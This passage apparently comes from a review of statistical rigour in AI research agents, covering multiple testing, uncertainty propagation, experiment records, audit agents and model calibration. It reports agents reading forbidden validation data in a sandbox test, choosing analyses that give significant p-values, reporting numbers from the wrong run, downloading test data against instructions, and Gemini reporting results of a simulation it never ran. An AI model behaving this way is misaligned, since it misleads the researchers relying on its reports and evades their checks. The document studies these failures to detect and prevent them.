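Any of these methods fails if an agent runs a test and leaves it out of the count. Sargsyan proposes preventing this in the software instead of instructing the agent to count every test. The only function that can run a test also calculates the threshold, makes the decision and updates the budget, so an agent working through it cannot compare a p-value with 5% instead of the calculated threshold. The software also chooses the statistical test and gives each hypothesis its own portion of validation data. The agent's code can freely explore a separate dataset, but the sandbox Sargsyan built does not contain the validation files.

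To test the sandbox, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the validation file was, instructed it to load any validation data it could find, and rewarded only validation accuracy. All 99 working programs it wrote read the file when they ran normally, but none could read it in the sandbox. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file. The sandbox is a separate component that the main program does not yet use.

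Correcting for the number of hypotheses tested does not fix invalid p-values. In one case study, a common test that treated overlapping portions of the data as independent gave three of five proposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test gave the same three improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1. The valid test needs separate data for every hypothesis, so 100 hypotheses would each get only 1% of the validation data.

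Such software also cannot help when an agent has already explored the only dataset. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, propose rerunning the agent on many random subsamples to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis gives a small p-value. If the reported p-value is p, the corrected value is

p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

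where a₁ is how often the agent chooses the analysis on subsamples where it gives a p-value of p or less, and a₀ is how often it does so on the others. If p is 0.02, a₁ is 60% and a₀ is 25%, the corrected value is 0.047. In one re-analysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant, despite explicitly trying to limit its search.

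The agents also tried to correct their own p-values for multiple testing, but this failed because the list of analyses they corrected for depended on the data. The method requires rerunning an agent many times, which is expensive, and the agent must choose the same analysis fairly often. It is therefore poorly suited to prompts such as "find me something interesting", where fresh data would be more useful.

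### Nominate, confirm and disclose

A laboratory should pick candidates using one set of data, confirm them on another, and report how many the system tried. In the yield example, the robot could pick the top five of its 100 recipes and run each one four more times, in different wells and on another day, alongside fresh runs of the standard recipe. The laboratory should fix the number of runs and the criterion for success beforehand, or use an e-value. If it uses p-values from the fresh runs alone, it has to correct for five tests, not 100. If none of the five passes and the laboratory tests the next five, it has to count that round too.

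The number of candidates tried still matters after a successful confirmation, because it affects the prior. A recipe that a chemist had good reason to expect to work is more plausible than the best of 100 random ones, even if both have the same confirmation result. The number matters even more when there are no fresh data. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes a task in which a supervisor asks for a report on only one of 12 experiments, with a p-value of 0.031. If none of the 12 had a real effect, the chance of at least one p-value that small would still be 31%. The Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests is 0.0042.

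The count should include abandoned runs, alternative analyses and early looks at the data. It should come from the software's log, because an agent's summary may leave some of these out. Few systems have a public log of this kind. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public copies of the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

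## Passing uncertainty from one stage to the next

Suppose an AI research system prepares a sample, measures it, identifies the product, tests a hypothesis and writes up the result, and each of these five stages succeeds in 95 out of 100 runs. If failures at different stages are unrelated, all five stages succeed in 0.95⁵ = 77% of runs. If the stages all fail in the same five runs, that rises to 95%, and if they always fail in different runs, it falls to 75%. Multiplying the five success rates therefore means assuming that the failures are unrelated.

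Even if the confidence stated for each stage is calibrated, the chance that every stage succeeds also depends on how the stages are related. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must complete two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent states 50% confidence in each, so its confidences are calibrated. Multiplying them gives 25%, which is correct only if the steps are independent. The agent would succeed half the time if both steps depended on the same coin landing heads, and never if one step needed heads and the other tails.

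The correct way to calculate the chance that every stage works is to multiply the chance that the first works by the chance that the second works given that the first did, and so on. If the first stage works on 95% of nights, and each of the four later stages works on 98% of the nights when all the earlier ones did, the whole chain works on 0.95 × 0.98⁴ = 88% of nights. A laboratory can estimate these figures from its logs, but in a long chain the estimates for later stages may rest on few nights, because every earlier stage must have worked.

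When stages share causes of failure, they tend to fail in the same runs, so the chance that every stage succeeds is usually higher than the product of their individual success rates. Lin and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated household, where an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B did chores in up to 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 were correct 62% of the time.

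Multiplying stated confidences also carries forward any overconfidence in them, and this error can be much larger than the one from ignoring dependence between stages. In one set of maths questions that Qwen2.5-32B answered in chains of four, overconfidence in the individual answers accounted for about 47 percentage points of the error in the product, and dependence between the answers for about 5. It makes sense to check each stage's calibration first. A laboratory with enough complete runs can skip the multiplication and count how often whole runs succeed.

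### What a stage can hand on

A stage that measures something can pass on a single best value, a value with an error bar, a set of plausible values, or a joint statistical model. The choice matters most when the same error affects several values.

Suppose a robot measures the melting points of ten batches of a compound with one thermometer. Each reading has a random error of 0.4 °C. The thermometer's calibration has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 °C, and any error in it affects all ten readings equally. Each melting point therefore has a standard uncertainty of √(0.4² + 1.5²) = 1.55 °C. One later stage compares two batches whose melting points differ by 2.0 °C to see whether one is impure. Another stage compares the average of all ten melting points with a published value that is 1.5 °C higher.

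| What the first stage passes on | Difference between two batches | Average minus published value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values only | 2.0 °C | −1.5 °C |
| Values with error bars | 2.0 ± 2.2 °C | −1.5 ± 0.5 °C |
| Values with the shared error identified | 2.0 ± 0.6 °C | −1.5 ± 1.5 °C |

Passing on only the error bars reverses both conclusions. The software misses a difference of 3.5 standard uncertainties between the batches, and it reports a disagreement with the published value that an ordinary calibration error could explain. Every error bar is correct, but "± 1.55 °C" doesn't show that most of the uncertainty comes from a shared thermometer.

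A set of plausible values keeps this information. The first stage draws 1,000 possible thermometer errors, calculates all ten melting points for each, and saves each set of ten as a row. Every later stage then runs once on each row, and the spread of the final answers gives their uncertainty. This extends Monte Carlo propagation from one measurement to the whole chain. The rows can also hold alternatives that no error bar can express, such as the four rival identifications of the six-element powder. But the values in each row have to stay together, or the information about their shared error is lost again.

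The main drawback is computing time. Dara takes a median of 89 seconds per diffraction pattern, so 1,000 rows would take about 25 hours. Thirty rows would take 45 minutes and still give the standard deviation to within about 13%. If a later stage is a language model, its answers may also vary between runs on the same row, so the system should run some rows twice to measure that variation separately.

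A joint model treats the thermometer error, the melting points and the hypothesis as unknowns in one calculation, so later data can correct earlier results. If a reference compound's measured melting point is 1.4 °C too low the next day, the model can revise all ten melting points. However, someone has to describe every stage with probabilities, which is difficult for a language model, and one bad assumption can distort all the results. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal that every component of an agent should pass on a full probability distribution, but none of the agent systems in the 120 papers they reviewed does this.

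For simple calculations, it takes less work to have the first stage list the sources of each uncertainty, such as "0.4 °C from this reading, 1.5 °C from the calibration of thermometer 3". The uncertainties package for Python and Measurements.jl for Julia do this automatically. They store how each value depends on the original inputs, so subtracting a value from itself gives exactly zero with no uncertainty. Both packages use the straight-line approximation, and the record of these dependencies is lost when a program writes the value as "150.0 ± 1.55" in a text file or a language model's prompt.

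### What the record has to hold

Later stages also need a record of what happened in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that carry out physical experiments, proposes recording the commanded condition, the realised condition and the observation separately. In its hypothetical example, a robot told to dispense 200 microlitres delivers either 200 or 188, with equal probability, and the reaction works only at 200. Software that receives only the commanded volume with each result will calculate that the recipe works half the time. That is true for this robot but not for one with a better pipette. Weighing each dispensed volume would separate the recipe's reliability from the robot's. Reporting an average with an error bar, 194 ± 6 microlitres, would not help, because the robot never dispenses 194.

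Each trial in the record also has one of five statuses:

| Trial status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid positive | The preparation and measurement were sound, and the effect appeared |
| Valid negative | The preparation and measurement were sound, and the effect did not appear |
| Censored | The trial was sound, but the response is known only to lie in a range, such as below a detection limit |
| Inconclusive | The readings cannot settle the question, for example because the detector was saturated |
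| Execution failure | The intended experiment did not take place, for example because a transfer failed |

Suppose 20 runs of a recipe give 12 valid positives, 3 valid negatives and 5 failed transfers. The recipe worked in 80% of the 15 valid runs, but counting the failed transfers as negatives would lower this to 60%. The 80% could also be wrong if the transfers failed because the product had turned to gum, so Xu and colleagues keep the failed runs in the history.

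Claims have their own five statuses because one trial rarely settles a claim. A claim is open when the system nominates it and pending during follow-up. It becomes supported if it meets a criterion set in advance, and unsupported if it fails. It becomes orthogonally confirmed only after it also holds up in new observations. The observations that led to the nomination cannot be used as confirmation. For example, the 57.5% reading that made the luckiest of 100 recipes the winner cannot help confirm the claim about that recipe.

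New observations can still share errors with the old ones, so Xu and colleagues want the record to list the errors the tests have in common. The scheme is their proposal, not an established standard.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built and tested a record that tracks hypotheses instead of trials. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives each hypothesis a probability and a log that the agent can add to but not edit. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or higher and as refuted only at 20% or lower, and it shelves hypotheses it cannot test further.

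In one example, a hypothesis started at 35%, fell to 16% after a piece of evidence, and was eventually marked refuted. By Bayes' rule, the drop from 35% to 16% implies that the evidence was about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. A reader can then ask whether the test was that informative.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave the protocol to an agent based on GPT-5.5 and asked it which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. A comparison agent with ordinary planning tools spent 83% of its research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a probability. The agent with the protocol did so regularly, and either gave each hypothesis a verdict or shelved it.

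The protocol's weakness is that the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported, so either the agent chose those hypotheses well or it tested them too gently. Hypotheses it made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for support. That figure came partly from evidence about the earlier hypotheses, and under the rule of Xu and colleagues such evidence could not confirm the new one. In each task, however, the agent tested its final rule on compounds it had not examined when forming the rule.

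An older notation, NUSAP, records how good a number is. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it in 1990 for science that informs policy, and the name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the yield from four runs, the first three would be 72, per cent and ± 3 percentage points (k = 2). The assessment might be "probably a little high, since nobody has weighed the pump's output since March". The pedigree describes how the number was produced, often with a score for each phase, such as 4 out of 4 for calibration and 1 out of 4 for sampling.

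Pedigree marks cannot go into a propagation formula, but they are still useful because two yields with the same error bar may deserve very different amounts of trust. A claim record could combine the three schemes by including Xu and colleagues' trial statuses, a log of probabilities like Takahara and Mizoguchi's, and a pedigree for each important number.

### Doubt about the agent's own choices

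An agent makes choices of its own, such as how to subtract the background from a diffraction pattern, and it might choose differently if it started again. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty about a decision yₜ into two parts:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are. The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which is the uncertainty inherited from them.

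Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two ways to subtract the background. It always reports a new compound after the first and a known one after the second. If someone asks for its conclusion ten times after it has chosen, it will give the same answer every time. The intrinsic uncertainty is zero, but the total is one bit, the same as for a coin toss, and all of it is inherited from the choice of method.

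Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible path. UProp instead samples ten decisions at each step, follows one of them to the next step, and repeats the whole run ten times. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differ.

Duan and colleagues judged UProp by how often it gave a wrong run a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. On computer tasks, UProp averaged 77.1% across five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 74.8% for the best simpler method. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the figures were 62.8% and 59.3%. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the results on the computer tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points.

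Those gains are modest, and the method only partly suits a laboratory. It assumes that an agent's decisions fully determine what it observes next, which is not true of a noisy instrument, so measurement uncertainty has to be estimated another way. Ten complete runs are practical when an agent is analysing saved data but not when each run needs a furnace. The method will also make an agent appear certain if it makes the same mistake every time.

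Asking the agent for a probability takes much less compute. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. The table shows the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions with a search tool | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same questions | +25 | +61 |
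| Qwen3.5-9B, household chores | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household chores | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were far too confident late in a run, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 answers. In the household task, successful runs tended to finish early, so a run still going near the limit would probably fail, and the agents did not lower their confidence enough. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence in the overall average. A single correction fitted to all steps made the average look nearly perfect but left the late error almost unchanged. A laboratory should therefore check calibration separately at each stage.

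In the household task, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast. It ranked runs correctly 76% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 53% for the stated probabilities. For Llama the figures were 77% and 29%, so its forecasts were worse than guessing. On the search questions, however, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count. The agents also gave little warning when they made their first mistake, which happened on average about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and about a fifth for Llama. Both stated about 85% confidence in that step, but no more than 10% of those runs succeeded.

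### How records fail

A good record does not help if the writing stage takes the wrong number from it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers from 18 papers that agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark back to the agents' files. Of the 53 reported results without proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, run or statistic. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, such values make up 81% of the results without proper support.

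One paper reported as a result a relative error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported one run's result as the average of three. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a log line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for the reported number does not catch these mistakes, because the files do contain the number. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It tries up to ten nearby values as decoys, much as proteomics software does with peptides. For example, the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its label fits the surrounding words better than every decoy's label does.

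Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 results the checker certified. But the checker certified only about a third of the traceable results, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same extracts as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. A simpler approach is to prevent unsupported results by having the writing stage insert each number through a link to its run, quantity and statistic.

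Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested whether AI auditors can find claims that contradict the record. They took 50 claims from each of three systems that had built classifiers for variable stars, and altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better. Their own system, DiscoveryAgent, saves every query with its results and code in a series of organised checkpoints. Auditors based on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 on those records, on a scale that combines missed errors and false alarms. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 errors and raised one false alarm would score about the same. The auditors scored 0.27 when they had only the report to read.

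The auditors did worse with records from a general coding agent and from Kosmos, an AI research system that links the statements in its reports to code or papers. One altered Kosmos claim gave the coverage in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in another file that the data summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. This changed no numbers but hid from readers a reason to doubt the result. All three auditors missed the removal, since the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

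Audit agents also helped people find errors. Four reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors in an hour, while four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups were small, and every planted error contradicted something in the record. An audit that compares the report with the record will not detect an error that is in both, such as temperatures from a thermometer that reads 1.4 °C low.

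An organised record still makes such an error easier to repair once someone discovers it. In one case, an audit agent traced a suspicious result to the round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data against instructions. The researchers restored the checkpoint from before that round and reran the later work. Similarly, if a laboratory's records linked each claim to the measurements behind it, a laboratory that discovered the thermometer error could re-examine every claim that relied on one of the ten melting points.

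## How well language models weigh evidence

An AI research system can have a complete record of its evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Three studies from 2026 tested how well language models weigh evidence. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the tasks left very different parts of the problem to the model. In one study, agents often ignored results they had just gathered. In another, two leading models gave probabilities that scored worse than answering 50% every time. In the third, models calculated exact posteriors.

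### Agents that ignore their own results

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which metal ions are in a solution by adding reagents and watching for precipitates. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds, the programs that run an agent's loop and pass tool results to the model.

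To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers took a sample of traces, the logs of what an agent wrote, did and observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first marked passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to a hypothesis, each with a supporting quotation. It then linked passages to each other, for example a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting networks for good and bad patterns of reasoning.

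| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---:|
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% |
| Hypothesis stated but not tested | 53% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| Belief revised because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is a share of traces, not of results. If an agent overlooked one result in 20 at random, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one overlooked result. Some of the unused results may also have been unimportant. The pattern was most common, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, which the agents did best. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent never met evidence against its hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail to revise a belief when they should.

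The results for the hypothesis-driven tasks are more worrying. In these tasks, 60% of traces had unused evidence and 63% had an untested hypothesis. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two of the tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces and was also one of the models under test. Its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time on 25 traces, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. The labels also cover only what an agent wrote down, and a model may take a result into account without mentioning it. All three models are now old, especially GPT-4o, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents.

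### Forecasting biology experiments

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models directly for probabilities. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, drawn from real biological data. A hypothesis might be that a drug makes a gene more active in a cancer cell line, that a cell line needs a gene to grow, or that a genetic variant affects a trait. The model is given up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that one more experiment, whose result is hidden, supports the hypothesis.

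One hypothesis was that a line of mesothelioma cells needs the gene DIS3L. The experiment would support this only if disabling the gene gave a growth score of −0.5 or lower. Two other mesothelioma lines had scores of −0.25 and −0.45. The prompt did not state how similar such cell lines usually are, so the model had to judge that for itself. (The hidden result did not support the hypothesis.)

Igoe and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome θ, which is 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it does not:

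Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − θᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis receives a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it assigns a probability of 20% to every hypothesis that turns out to be supported and 10% to every other. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. But if half the hypotheses are supported, its Brier score is the average of 0.8² and 0.1², or 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every hypothesis.

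The two leading models in the test had a milder version of this problem. GPT-5.6-Sol had an AUROC of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.288, and Claude Opus 5 had 0.75 and 0.277. Both ranked the hypotheses usefully, but their probabilities scored worse than a constant 50% would have. Igoe and colleagues call the models "underconfident", meaning that hypotheses were supported more often than the models' probabilities implied. The probabilities were too low, which is different from being too close to 50%.

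### How much the 50:50 split explains

Igoe and colleagues balanced the benchmark so that half of the hypotheses are supported, but the standard prompt did not mention this split. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and the cells need the gene in 9.7% of the gene and cell line pairs.

If a model assumed a natural rate of 10% true hypotheses on a benchmark where half are true, it would start from odds of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and its final odds would be nine times too low. Its estimate would be 25% for a hypothesis that deserved 75%. In an ordinary screen, where most hypotheses are false, 25% could be the right answer for the same evidence.

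The results for each kind of hypothesis fit this explanation fairly well. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probability and how often such hypotheses were supported.

| Hypotheses about | Brier score, GPT-5.6-Sol | Brier score, Opus 5 | Calibration error, GPT-5.6-Sol | Calibration error, Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
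| Genes that cells need | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The genetic variants come from a catalogue of published associations, which contains many positive results and few negative ones. There was therefore less reason to assume a low rate for the variants, and both models were much better calibrated on them. Opus 5 also clearly beat the constant forecast.

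However, the base rate is probably not the whole explanation. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a prior of 50%, calibration improved only modestly and ranking got worse. Either the models could not apply the instruction properly or something else was also wrong. The 10% rate is also only approximate for the benchmark, because it excludes genes whose answer is almost always the same. It is reasonable to infer that the artificial split accounts for much of the poor score on the first two kinds of hypothesis, and that the models' probabilities would look better in an ordinary screen.

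### Single updates that are too large

Too low a base rate cannot explain how the models reacted to individual results, because Igoe and colleagues compared only updates that started from similar probabilities. They showed the models evidence one piece at a time and measured each update in decibans, the logarithmic unit for Bayes factors. If a model's updates are the right size, an update of 10 decibans should go with a tenfold increase in the odds that the hypothesis is true.

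The slope of the justified update against the model's actual update is 1 when the model updates by the right amount and less than 1 when it updates too much. The small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. When it updated by 10 decibans, the evidence justified only about 1.3, so the model treated a Bayes factor of about 1.35 as if it were 10. The slopes for GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 were higher but still below 1.

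Some of this overreaction may come from noise in the measurement. A model that writes out its probabilities gives slightly different ones each time, which flattens the slope, just as a noisy thermometer flattened the fitted effect of temperature on yield. Although the individual updates were large, after 16 results Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 decibans towards the right answer on average, a factor of about 1.4 in the odds.

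GPT-5.6-Sol was weak at judging how much each result should count, but it was good at combining evidence. In one test, Igoe and colleagues paired a result that supported the hypothesis with a constructed one showing an equal effect in the opposite direction. They compared each model's reaction to the pair with the sum of its reactions to the two results separately. The discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-Sol, compared with 1.55 for Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning.

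### Calculating when the probabilities are given

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) removed the need for that judgement by using a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld. Each of its five worlds has eight invented kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of each property for each kind of protein, and the exact relation between the properties and the readings. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a probability for each protein. A separate program calculates the correct posterior from the same evidence.

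A smaller example used four equally likely proteins and a single reading of −1.47 for a measured property. That property has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The reading is 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins, so the correct posterior for Xylocorein is 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 64.3% when it had to answer at once. With reasoning switched on, it calculated the probability densities and got 96.7%.

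The full tests gave similar results. None of the five models updated accurately without reasoning. By the end of a run, the true protein's probability was at least 30 percentage points lower than when an exact Bayesian program chose the experiments and did the updates. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program's performance throughout. Gemma's mistakes were arithmetic errors, and it often wrote thousands of words rechecking an answer that was already right.

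In a harder version, the properties depend on each other and the readings are noisy, so no simple formula gives the posterior. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on this version with and without the ability to run code. Here are its answers for an example with four proteins and two readings.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 37% | 36% |
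| Glycorectin | 1% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 27% | 26% |

When it could not run code, Gemini correctly identified a Monte Carlo simulation as the right method, but then described running one and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence could have raised. Their true probabilities were 16% and 26%. With a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and got nearly the right answer. Gemma 4 31B did not invent a simulation when it had no code, so not all reasoning models have this fault.

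Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite, someone could guarantee a profit by selling it a bet on each. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they found such inconsistencies in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of question. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A research system that asks separate agents for related probabilities should therefore collect the answers and check that they are consistent.

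### Why the three studies differ

For the three positive glow tests in the enzyme screen, a prompt like ProteinWorld's would give the prior and the share of inactive compounds that are coloured and so always dim the glow. A reasoning model can then calculate the answer, 34%. A prompt like EDB-Bio's would describe the assay and the results, and the model would have to think of coloured compounds and estimate how common they are. If it didn't, it would get 98% even with perfect arithmetic. In a run like those of Ríos-García and colleagues, the three results would be scattered through a long log. Nobody would ask for a probability, and the agent might move on to the next compound.

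The studies also used different models, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B calculated exact posteriors while Opus 5 scored worse than a constant forecast, probably because Gemma received all the probabilities it needed. The age or strength of the models does not explain this difference.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with the right tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific discovery. This is convincing when a laboratory has a good statistical model of its measurements, as it might for a well-studied assay. Their second test, a game of 20 Questions about animals, required models to judge for themselves how well each animal fitted the answers. But it compared the final probabilities with the model's own earlier judgements, so it tested whether those judgements were consistent, not whether they were right. EDB-Bio is the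 more relevant test for a new hypothesis supported by a mixture of published results.

Igoe and colleagues queried GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 in July and August 2026, and newer models may do better. The test set and evaluation code are public, so a laboratory can run the same test on the model it plans to use.

### Training with proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is one that gives a forecaster its best expected score for stating its true probability. The Brier score is an example. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being supported and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

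0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

which is smallest when p is 70%. A penalty equal to the plain difference between p and the outcome would not work. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 100%, so it would teach a model to exaggerate.

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on EDB-Bio with proper scoring rules and called the resulting models Ibis0. One version states a probability in text, and its reward was one minus the squared error. Another is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with the logarithmic score, which is also proper. The last column of the table shows the effect of rescaling the probabilities afterwards, a remedy that takes less compute and is discussed below.

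| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, before training | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, probability in text | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Training made a small model better at this task than two much larger ones. The version that answers in text also updated by nearly the right amount, with a slope of 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so good final probabilities do not guarantee that each update was reasonable. About half of the test measurements on genetic variants had appeared in the training evidence, but removing all overlaps changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005.

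The benefit was much smaller for unfamiliar kinds of hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. It clearly beat a constant prediction of 50% only on genes that cells need, where it scored 0.234, compared with 0.254 on drugs and 0.299 on genetic variants (lower is better). It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

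Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the better calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. In a screen where 10% are true, Ibis0 would have the opposite problem to the untrained models, with odds nine times too high. A hypothesis it rated at 90% would have a 50% chance of being true. A laboratory would have to correct for its own base rate before using the model's probabilities.

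Calibrated beliefs can also help in choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues had a program use Ibis0 to estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and then choose the best one. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose. The comparison is biased towards Ibis0, because they also used Ibis0 to measure the information gained. Asking Ibis0 directly for the best experiment worked no better than asking the other models, so the advantage came from the explicit calculation.

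The same kind of training can teach an agent to predict its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B for stating, at every step, a probability of success that matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. On a simulated shopping task, all six reward formulas that Hathidara compared, including the plain difference, gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. This doesn't show that the plain difference is safe to use, because exaggerated probabilities don't lower AUROC if they are in the right order.

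### Rescaling the probabilities

Rescaling adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. The method Igoe and colleagues used, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A laboratory chooses a and b by comparing past forecasts with what happened. The number b raises or lowers all the probabilities, which corrects for a wrong base rate. With natural logarithms, a = 1 and b = 2.2 multiply the odds by nine and turn 25% into 75%. If a is less than 1, the probabilities move closer together, which corrects for extreme answers.

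Rescaling reduced the calibration errors of GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 to about 0.02 and 0.03, as low as those of the trained models. Rescaling can't improve how the models rank hypotheses, so their Brier scores remained worse than the Ibis0 classifier's. For a laboratory that uses a commercial model and cannot retrain it, rescaling is probably the best place to start. The laboratory has to save enough of the model's forecasts, with their outcomes, to fit two numbers for each kind of hypothesis. A new assay has no such records, and a correction fitted to one screen will be wrong for another with a different share of true hypotheses.

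### Making the agent calculate and record its updates

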